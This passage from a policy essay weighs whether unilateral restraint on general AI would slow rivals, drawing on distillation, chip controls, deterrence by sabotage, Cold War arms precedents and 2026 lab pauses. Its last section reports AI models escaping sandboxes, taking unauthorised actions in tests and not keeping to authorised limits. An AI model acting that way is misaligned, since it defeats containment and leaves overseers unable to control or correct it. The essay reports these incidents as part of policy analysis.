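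Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and he acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. This suggests that distillation matters to a company whose competitors still use it. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if every company lost access to distillation at once.

### How long a frozen lead would last

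tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the useful figure is what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. For a narrow-only policy, the nearest equivalent is the time that Chinese developers would need to reach the level at which American ones had stopped.

Suppose every American company stopped developing general AI today. The estimates above give these rough answers:

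| What Chinese developers do next | Months to reach the American level |
|---|---|
| Keep their present, assisted pace | about 7 |
| The same, if unreleased American models are two months further ahead | about 9 |
| Lose all drafting, but keep doubling their effective computing power every 3¼ months | 6.5 to 13 |
| Lose all drafting and double it half as fast | 13 to 26 |

Effective computing power includes better algorithms as well as more chips. The lower ends of the last two ranges assume that Chinese companies keep everything they have copied and can build on it. The upper ends assume that the copied gains don't carry over to their next models, so they have to make up the whole 16-fold gap themselves. The halved speed in the last row is only an illustration, but some slowing is likely, because many of the better algorithms have come from the American companies that would have stopped.

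If the Americans kept selling their existing models, Chinese developers could keep distilling them and would probably approach the level of those models at about their present pace. They would need their own research to go beyond it. A strict narrow-only policy would make the American lead last longer by taking those models off the market, but on these figures the lead would still be gone in one or two years.

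ChinaTalk is more optimistic because it considers milder policies. If American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, and drafting behind them is worth about six months to Chinese companies, the Chinese companies are delayed by roughly as much as the releases. Meanwhile, the Americans keep improving models that nobody outside can copy. By the institute's scale, losing half their computing power would eventually shorten the Americans' lead by about 3¼ months, which is less than one might expect. Under either policy, the leader keeps advancing and can speed up again if a follower gets too close.

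Even a two-year lead may be too short to make the risk very small, which Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks would take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he recommends that the United States pause as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while also working to slow China down.

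### Where the engineers, chips and customers would go

None of those timings accounts for researchers moving abroad. American companies are good at keeping the people who could help their rivals most. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, but Epoch reports that the great majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. If general AI became illegal in the United States, researchers who wanted to keep working on it would have to leave. Some would choose Europe or the Gulf, but China would be an obvious destination for many who grew up there.

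Customers might matter as much. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so if they gained a tenth of the two American companies' revenue, their income would roughly double. Chan told Congress in written testimony that limited capital and limited access to computing power constrain Chinese labs. ChinaTalk doubts that revenue lost by American companies would necessarily go to Chinese ones. That doubt is more plausible for a slowdown, in which American models stay on sale, than for a withdrawal. Switching can be easy. The American company Cursor, for example, has already built a coding model on top of a Chinese open-weight one. But open-weight models are free to download, so a developer can win many users and earn little from them.

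Chips are the most uncertain item. American companies are short of them, and Amazon doesn't expect to meet demand this year or next, so Nvidia can sell the chips it doesn't sell to China to other buyers, usually American ones. If American companies stopped training and selling general models, much of that demand would disappear. Narrow AI would use some of the surplus, but chips would become cheaper for everyone else, and chipmakers that had lost their best customers at home would push harder for permission to sell abroad.

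A country's withdrawal might therefore slow its followers at first and speed them up later. Within months they would have no new American models to copy, but they would need years to build data centres and attract large numbers of researchers. This order is a guess, since nobody has observed such a withdrawal. A single company's withdrawal is less likely to slow its rivals, because domestic competitors can hire its staff and buy its chips without crossing a border or breaking an export rule, and they lose little by having one fewer leader to copy.

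### Unilateral cuts in pollution

Economists have studied the same problem with pollution. In *Global Environmental Problems* (1991), Michael Hoel analyzed the effect of one country cutting its emissions without an agreement. If the countries never negotiate, the others respond by polluting somewhat more, but total emissions still fall. However, a cut made before negotiations can leave the total higher than it would otherwise have been.

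In a simplified example, each of two countries gains 12e − e²/2 from emitting e units and loses E²/2 from their combined emissions, E. If each chooses what is best for itself, each emits 4 units, for a total of 8, and has a payoff of 8. If one country cuts its emissions to 2, each further unit does less harm, so the other raises its own to 5. The total falls only to 7 because the increase offsets half of the cut.

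Now suppose the countries could sign a treaty limiting each to 2.4 units, for a total of 4.8. Each would get 14.4, so both would sign. But if the first country has already promised to emit only 2 whatever happens, the second would get 23 by staying out, so it refuses, and the total is 7 instead of 4.8. In Hoel's own model, the countries bargain over exact amounts, and the total rises only under some assumptions. The reason is similar, since a country that has already made its concession has less to offer in return for anyone else's.

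This argument carries over to AI fairly well. If China wants the United States to stop developing general AI, an American law that bans it unconditionally gives China what it wants and weakens its reason to sign an agreement. A pause that can end gives the United States a better bargaining position, and Lifland hopes it would also convince China that the United States was serious. The argument fails if China doesn't mind American development, because the United States would then have had nothing to trade.

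In other respects AI differs from pollution. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so in Hoel's model without negotiations the other country's response never outweighs the cut. A general AI project may be more dangerous in one country than in another, which is why A's withdrawal could raise the total risk from 0.14 to 0.20 in the earlier example even without negotiations. On the other hand, AI developers that build on a leader's work lose that help when the leader stops, whereas polluters don't need a leader's emissions to produce their own.

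### Chip controls and better security

A country that gives up general AI could also try to slow its rivals directly. The United States could do this with chips, because it makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. By the end of 2027, American chips will supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others and rent still more in foreign data centres.

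Export controls work where governments enforce them. Malaysia began requiring export permits after Washington threatened to restrict shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, reportedly delayed releases when rented chips became harder to get in late 2026. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that controls have substantially slowed China but are not an absolute barrier, and notes that they hamper the industry as a whole more than any one training run.

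One objection to controls is that they encourage substitutes. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. However, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. Shortages also make distillation more attractive. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

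Export controls depend on other governments, such as that of the Netherlands, where the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines is based. These governments might not keep up restrictions to protect a lead that the United States had abandoned. Even if they did, the controls would only delay rivals. In the example with A and B, if B takes no more care than before, a three-year delay would not lower the total risk unless somebody used the time to find better methods of controlling AI or to reach an agreement.

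The other half of Anthropic's recommendations concerns security. It argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028, although it has an obvious interest because it sells the models concerned. Its own measures include hiding its models' full reasoning and detecting suspicious accounts. It says early evidence shows that these measures reduce the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and that they might cost 5–7% of its revenue. It also expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and the code and commands a model produces remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

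A country that takes its general models off the market solves this problem completely but loses all the revenue from them. It still has to guard the stored models, because a thief who took one would get all the progress the country had made before it stopped. Deleting them would remove that danger but make it harder to return to general AI.

Losing the ability to copy a leader's models could eventually make rivals stronger. Zhang told his staff that distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it difficult "to truly surpass" the leaders. A company that expects to copy has little reason to build the research teams and infrastructure it would need to lead. An American leader that keeps developing general AI may therefore prefer rivals that depend on its models, but if it stopped, those rivals would have to develop without it.

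### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Deterrence is the most aggressive policy that could accompany restraint. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that no great power would let another gain overwhelming superiority through AI. A threatened state could corrupt its rival's training runs, disable the power or cooling of its computing centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and want governments to make it more stable, for instance by telling each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses.

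Hendrycks and his co-authors have competing developers in mind, but a country without general AI could make the same threat. Its position would be stronger in one way, since it would be demanding only what it had already done itself. It would also have no general AI project for the rival to attack in return, so the rival would have to retaliate against something else, such as its power grid or armed forces, which would make a wider war more likely.

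The threat also depends on knowing when to act. Algorithms are harder to track than chips, and a rival could spread its training over many sites or move it underground. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation. Even with good monitoring, analysts who have never worked on general AI would find it harder to judge how close a rival was to building it.

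The restrained country's position also weakens over time. As the rival's systems improve, they may find and repair the weaknesses that sabotage relies on and make the rival's own cyberattacks more dangerous. The threat of sabotage is therefore most credible early on, when the evidence that the project is dangerous is weakest and an attack would be hardest for a president to justify. If the rival expects the country to hesitate until it is too late, the threat won't stop the project, and the country will have to choose between backing down and starting a war with a nuclear power.

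## Past cases in which one state held back first

No government has given up general AI, but several have stopped making a weapon or using a dangerous technology without waiting for their rivals to agree. The United States went first in four cases since 1969, and its rivals promptly matched it in only one.

### Biological weapons, 1969

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons. He confined American work to defensive research, such as immunisation, and ordered plans to dispose of the stocks. He set no conditions, though he hoped other nations would do the same, and he backed a British draft treaty.

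The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) report that Nixon's advisers told him these weapons acted slowly, kept badly in storage and were of little use on a battlefield. The advisers also pointed out that the country already had a large nuclear arsenal. It kept its chemical weapons, which officials valued more. Protests against the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam gave Nixon a further reason to make a peaceful gesture.

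Secret trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale. According to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, it is plausible that Nixon was trying to mislead poorer countries into believing that this cheap alternative to the atomic bomb was not worth having.

Soviet diplomats had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. By August 1970 American officials saw signs that the Soviet position was changing, and a year later the United States and the Soviet Union published identical drafts of a ban on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, had no system of inspections.

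The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its programme into the largest the world has known. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

The Americans had tried to prove that they were keeping their word by publicising the destruction of their stocks and inviting the Soviet health minister to a converted facility. A senior Russian academic later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did. Nixon's decision helped to produce a treaty but did not stop the Soviet programme. In the example with A and B, this would be like B signing a ban on general AI while h, the chance that B builds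 it, stayed the same.

### Plutonium reprocessing, 1976–77

The closest parallel to a narrow-only policy comes from nuclear power. Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, which reprocessing plants can separate for reuse as reactor fuel. But separated plutonium can also be used in bombs, and in the 1970s more countries were planning to build reprocessing plants.

President Ford acted first, halting the start-up of a new American plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel five days before the 1976 election, after a secret study, according to an account published by PBS. His reasons, according to a fact sheet in the Ford Library, were that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons had to take precedence over economic interests and that countries could expand nuclear power without reprocessing their fuel.

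In April 1977 his successor, Carter, deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and called for a concerted effort among all nations. He said American experience showed nuclear power could be viable and economic without reprocessing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*, the plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, would get no federal money or encouragement. The conference paper *The 1977 US policy to defer reprocessing* notes that Carter intended the policy as an example to the rest of the world.

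Tegmark similarly argues that tool AI can give a country most of the benefits of AI without the dangerous part. Carter's position also suited him politically. He could promise environmentalists action against nuclear weapons while assuring the industry that he still supported reactors, according to *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977-1981* (2002).

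The other main reprocessing countries did not follow:

- France expanded its plant at La Hague and signed contracts to reprocess foreign fuel.
- Britain approved a large new plant at Sellafield in 1978, partly to serve Japanese customers, and opened it in 1994.
- Japan started its Tokai plant in 1977 and later began building a much larger one at Rokkasho. It needed American consent to use Tokai because the fuel came from the United States, and the Carter administration gave that consent within months of announcing its own policy.

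These countries were allies, so they had no reason to suspect a military trick. But France and Japan had little uranium or oil of their own, and after the 1973 oil crisis they wanted to get as much energy as possible from each tonne of fuel. The United States had plenty of uranium and coal, so its example was easy to dismiss. Its withdrawal also left the French and British plants with one fewer potential competitor.

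Carter also tried to persuade other countries by sponsoring an international study of nuclear fuel cycles, which a court judgment on Justia describes as a search for alternatives with lower proliferation risks. The study ended in 1980, and France, Britain and Japan carried on reprocessing.

Because of the policy, Barnwell's owners never opened their plant, but the country as a whole lost little. President Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, according to the campaign group SRS Watch (2024). But uranium stayed cheap, and no company returned to commercial reprocessing. Keeny argues in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)* that the following two decades showed that Carter had been wise.

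Carter seems to have been right that nuclear power could do without reprocessing, but this did not persuade the countries he most needed to persuade. Britain closed the Sellafield plant only in 2018, after its customers had stopped placing orders. The American example may have had more influence on countries that had not yet built reprocessing plants. Washington would have found it harder to press South Korea and Taiwan to abandon reprocessing if American companies had been starting it at home, though that would show the effect of pressure more than of example.

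### Nuclear withdrawals, 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. President George H. W. Bush thought a treaty would take too long. His staff put together unilateral nuclear cuts in about three weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*.

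Bush announced the cuts on television on 27 September. The United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove similar weapons from ships, take its bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. He said the United States would do this whatever Moscow did, but he also listed the steps he wanted Moscow to take in return.

Gorbachev replied eight days later with a similar list and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Bush announced further cuts in January 1992, and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, followed the next day. Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

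Again, the United States gave up weapons it hardly needed. By then, conventional explosives could do almost everything short-range nuclear weapons had once done, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*. The navy already wanted nuclear missiles off its surface ships, and Bush was looking for ways to cut the budget deficit.

The Soviet government had its own reasons to agree. Declassified documents released by the National Security Archive (2016) show that Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. The Soviet economy was also collapsing, and one official estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Many senior Soviet officials still doubted that the American offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's side had to persuade them.

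The pledges were quick, but Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that they were not legally binding and neither side could verify them. No later treaty has limited these short-range weapons.

The cuts also depended on who was president, and another president might have done nothing after the same coup. Fuhrmann and Early compare several explanations for the cuts in *Following START* and conclude that Bush's personal willingness to take risks explains them best.

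### Anti-satellite tests, 2022

In April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to conduct tests that destroy satellites with missiles launched from Earth. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites five months earlier. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) explains that debris from such tests can stay in orbit for decades and threaten other satellites.

The United States gave up very little by promising not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. It had last shot down a satellite in 2008, and it kept the missiles. It also had more satellites to lose than any other country.

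Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea made the same promise within six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* later counted 34 countries that had followed the United States. They include all 27 members of the European Union, whose joint commitment has no legal force, as European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems* notes.

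Most of the countries that joined gave up something they had never done and were not planning to do. Only China, India, Russia and the United States have destroyed satellites in this way, and the first three have not joined.

A United Nations resolution in December 2022 called on all states to make the commitment. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. The Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) finds that the states that voted against it gave strikingly similar reasons. The resolution's narrow scope led some governments to support it and others to oppose it.

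Tong Zhao, writing in the annex to Bidgood and Revill, thinks US sponsorship was part of the problem. Moscow and Beijing can now resist a sensible proposal more when it comes from Washington than when it comes from a third country, so he suggests that other countries take the lead.

Other American space policy may have weakened the example further. In 2025 the Trump administration began Golden Dome, a missile defence project that is to include interceptors in orbit. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, warns that other states could see these as anti-satellite weapons and build their own.

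### Osgood's proposal

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for getting a hostile rival to reciprocate. He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. He thought that each superpower explained away the other's friendly acts as propaganda, and that a series of small but real concessions would be harder to explain away. The method works roughly as follows:

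1. A state announces that it intends to reduce tension, and describes each step before taking it.
2. It begins with steps that carry some risk but leave it able to retaliate if attacked.
3. It invites the rival to reply, without making the step conditional on a reply.
4. It carries out each step on schedule, where the rival can see it, and continues for some time even if the rival does nothing.
5. If the rival reciprocates, the next step is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state responds firmly enough to restore the balance, then tries again.

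The exchange of 1991–92 comes closest to Osgood's method. Bush announced his steps, invited specific replies and went further after Gorbachev responded. But he began with very large cuts, and relations were already good, whereas Osgood had in mind enemies who distrusted each other. The American decisions of 1969, 1977 and 2022 are poor tests of the method because most were single acts with no promise of a larger step to come.

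Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and extended the halt several times. It lasted about 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. Reagan said that the Soviets had finished their own tests and wanted to stop the Americans from catching up. His officials also remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had halted Soviet tests in 1958 and resumed them three years later.

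Gorbachev told Reagan privately about the halt only a day before announcing it, which made it look like a publicity stunt. The halt did not stop the American tests, but it helped revive talks on testing, and some scholars think that Soviet persistence began to wear down Western suspicion.

Gorbachev's second halt to nuclear testing, in October 1991, had a different result. It led members of Congress to propose a pause in American testing, which became law a year later, and the United States has not tested since. Gorbachev made nearly the same concession both times, but by 1991 the Cold War was over and the United States had finished most of its nuclear build-up.

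A strict narrow-only policy would break two of Osgood's rules. The state would make its whole concession at once, leaving no larger step to offer if the rival reciprocated, and it would give up general AI as a means of responding if the rival took advantage. A government following Osgood might instead start with a six-month cap on the computing power used in training, and promise a lower cap if its rival matched the first. A narrow-only policy could then be the last in a series of slowdowns.

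### When rivals reciprocated

The two Soviet test halts can be set beside the four American decisions. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Decision | Value to the state that stopped | Could rivals check? | Rivals' own reasons to stop | What the main rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Partly | Weak | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded |
| US reprocessing, 1977 | Low | Yes | Weak | Continued |
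| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | Moderate | Mostly | Weak | Continued |
| US nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Low | Partly | Strong | Replied in eight days |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1991 | Low | Mostly | Fairly strong | Stopped after a year |
| US anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Low | Yes | Weak | Did not join |

States that held back first usually gave up things they valued little. That helps explain why they were willing to go first, but not why only some rivals followed, because the value was low both when rivals followed and when they didn't.

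Visible compliance was not enough either. Anyone could see that Barnwell was closed, and many countries can track debris in orbit, yet both cases were failures. Visibility probably matters more after a rival agrees. The Soviet Union could sign the 1972 convention and break it because nobody could look inside its laboratories.

In these few cases, the outcomes best match whether the rival had its own reasons to stop. Bidgood and Revill reach a related conclusion about weapons programmes. They think a rival is more likely to reciprocate when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation, especially if development has levelled off. They also think a rival will read the signal correctly only if some trust already exists, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to create trust by going first.

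Their advice to choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse is difficult to apply to AI. Dismantling a general AI programme would show that a government was serious, but it would also remove the threat to resume racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on that threat.

### What the cases leave out

Bidgood and Revill caution that three cases are too few to support general conclusions. Adding more cases does not solve this, because historians and diplomats tend to remember dramatic successes. A government that holds back, gets no response and quietly resumes a few years later leaves much less of a record.

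One such disappointment, included in the annex to their study, began in 2019, when Russia said it would not deploy certain land-based missiles unless the United States did so first. The United States showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022, and Russia ended the policy in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich argues that the policy still slowed the arms race in Europe, though he acknowledges the objection that Russia may simply have been unable to build many of the missiles.

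India and Pakistan have each refrained from nuclear tests since 1998 without a treaty to bind them, a success that often goes unnoticed. Both have continued to modernise their forces, so the restraint has not extended beyond testing.

A more serious bias is that governments seldom give up anything important on their own, so history has few examples of the policy that matters most here. Nixon could renounce biological weapons because he had nuclear ones, and Bush could scrap nuclear artillery because he had precision bombs. A country that gave up general AI while its rival continued might have no substitute of comparable power. The small losses in the earlier cases are therefore very weak evidence of what it would lose.

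General AI also differs from these cases in its commercial value. Biological weapons, nuclear artillery and anti-satellite tests had no paying customers, so no company stood to gain much when a government stopped. Nuclear fuel reprocessing did have customers, and the other countries kept their plants and competed for contracts. General AI is much more useful across the economy than reprocessing was, so rivals have a stronger reason to continue.

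Compliance would also be harder to verify. A missile test leaves debris and an underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, but a data centre training a general model can look much like one running weather forecasts. Biology poses a similar problem. Christopher Park writes in the same annex that prohibited biological work is hard to tell apart from legitimate research, and that greater openness may therefore reassure no one. He suggests that states instead disclose how they train their troops and supervise sensitive research. A country that builds only narrow AI could similarly publish its rules for approving training runs and let outsiders question the people who apply them, though a rival that suspected a secret military project would still have grounds for doubt.

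The stage of development is also unfavourable. The United States and China are both still improving their general systems quickly, as the United States was improving its nuclear weapons in 1985. China also trails, so its leaders could see an American call for a joint halt as an attempt to stop them from catching up, much as Reagan saw Gorbachev's. They would find it harder to see an American withdrawal that way if it left China free to take the lead, but it would also give China an opportunity that Gorbachev never offered Reagan.

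The rival's reasons can change, as they did between the two Soviet test halts. The 1991 coup attempt also showed how quickly a scare can move a government to act. An accident with general AI might similarly prompt the country where it happened to act. Whether the rival followed would depend on whether it came to fear its own systems too, and Tan's model gives some reason to doubt that it would.

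## What happened when AI companies held back in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back several times without an agreement that bound their rivals. Each step was either a pause or an extra safeguard, and both companies kept building general AI throughout, so none of the steps was a narrow-only policy. Even so, their rivals' behaviour is the closest thing to direct evidence of how AI developers react when a competitor slows down.

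### A promise withdrawn in February

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what its competitors did. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, and was removed in the version that took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's stated reason was that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards.

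This is the earlier case of A and an unresponsive B. In a comment on LessWrong under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader roughly assumed that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic finishes first and 60% of the time if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the risk from racing is about 33%. Its withdrawal would raise the risk to 40% unless the other developers became at least a sixth less dangerous in response. The weakness of the argument is that every company can believe it is the careful one, and each earns money by acting on that belief.

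The revision gave rivals nothing to match, but Anthropic did hold back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a sceptical technology blog.

### Pauses after the summer's accidents

OpenAI's first training pause followed an accident. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

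At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training, after its Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and assigned researchers who normally train new models to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

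The two companies paused within a few weeks of each other, but each had its own accident to deal with, and the accidents alone seem enough to explain both pauses. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry instead saw the pauses as a direct result of *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter that supported slower development. One of them, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked the companies to act "proactively" next time, before losing control of anything.

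### Embedded evaluators

Amodei announced Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised almost immediately to match the commitment. Later that month, the White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. Altman's promise is the clearest case of matching in 2026, but OpenAI was already moving in the same direction. Three days before Amodei's essay, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the company's appeals for a slowdown. A day before the essay, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises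 it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Both companies had also asked METR, which tests AI models, to review their summer accidents before the essay appeared. Amodei may have influenced the form and timing of OpenAI's promise without being the reason for it.

The promise has also been hard to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says neither has given them full employee-like access. Such access is expensive and awkward even for a company with no safety failures to hide, because it still has trade secrets to protect.

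Other companies were less willing to slow down. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

### OpenAI's second pause and Google's autumn

In late September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox. It later said in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had done so "at a real competitive cost" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

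OpenAI's competitors continued to release models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Google introduced the first of its Gemini 4 models, Argon, on 1 October according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, though another newspaper's account puts it about two weeks later. Google's own announcements confirm the dates of the rest:

- On 28 October it announced Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called its strongest model.
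- On 10 November it opened Carbon to developers, businesses and consumers, as he wrote in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.
- On 12 November it released a cheaper model for everyday tasks, described in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*.
- On 18 November it released a model for complex coding and analysis, described in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

Neon replaced Argon after only seven weeks and took first place on an independent index of coding agents, according to The Free Press Journal.

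Google took one precaution with Carbon, giving it first to a group of cybersecurity defenders while Google continued testing safeguards, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). Everyone else got the model 13 days later. OpenAI and Anthropic had been releasing some models to selected partners first since at least the summer.

The releases don't show that Google sped up because OpenAI had stopped. Developing a large model takes months, so Google had probably done much of the work on Argon and Carbon before OpenAI's September pause. A change in Google's training schedule or safety spending would be a more important response, but outsiders can't see either. If Google had decided in October to slow down, the effect might not appear in its releases until 2027.

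### Six weeks of pretraining

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge collection of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei said no accident had prompted the delay, which makes it a better example of voluntary restraint than the earlier training pauses.

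Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days, so that people have time to study each model before companies use it to help build the next.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay. One reader on LessWrong wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches similarly complained that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining starts.

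Better evidence comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. Embedded evaluators with enough access could confirm whether it did, and Amodei had called them the key to verifying promises to slow down.

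Anthropic had commercial reasons to publicise the delay. Its shares had started trading 11 days earlier, and a reputation for caution may help it attract customers and staff. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day. Anthropic had also released new versions of two models earlier in November, so it still had new products to sell despite the delay.

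OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Under it, companies would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But Constantin found that the proposal set no first limit, named no one to check compliance and included no penalty for breaking the rules. It also did not commit OpenAI to a delay of its own. The proposal was not a reply to Amodei, because OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested the idea the week before.

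### Which steps rivals matched

OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's evaluators within days, and Google released Carbon in stages, as its rivals had done with their models. No company clearly gave up training time because a competitor had. One would expect this if companies care mainly about their position in the race. Two companies can both admit evaluators without either falling behind, but a company that matches a delay also loses time to every competitor that doesn't.

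Companies also face a legal obstacle to coordinating delays. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. A company can announce an evaluator programme on its own, but a joint decision by competitors to slow down could look like an agreement to restrict competition.

There were too few cases in 2026 to tell whether companies held back because they were imitating each other or for other reasons. The companies had similar accidents, read the same warnings and faced the same threat of regulation. The evidence for imitation would be much better if a company delayed training soon after a rival did, without having had an accident of its own, and let outsiders verify the delay.

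### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a safety-minded company does more good by competing than by staying out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes and copy its responsible practices to compete for talent. He also thinks publishing detailed analyses of risk improves public oversight.

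Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. When a candidate joins his company because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says once a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. This is a plausible explanation for why safeguards spread, but Amodei bases it on his own experience and doesn't count cases. He also runs a company that profits from continuing to compete.

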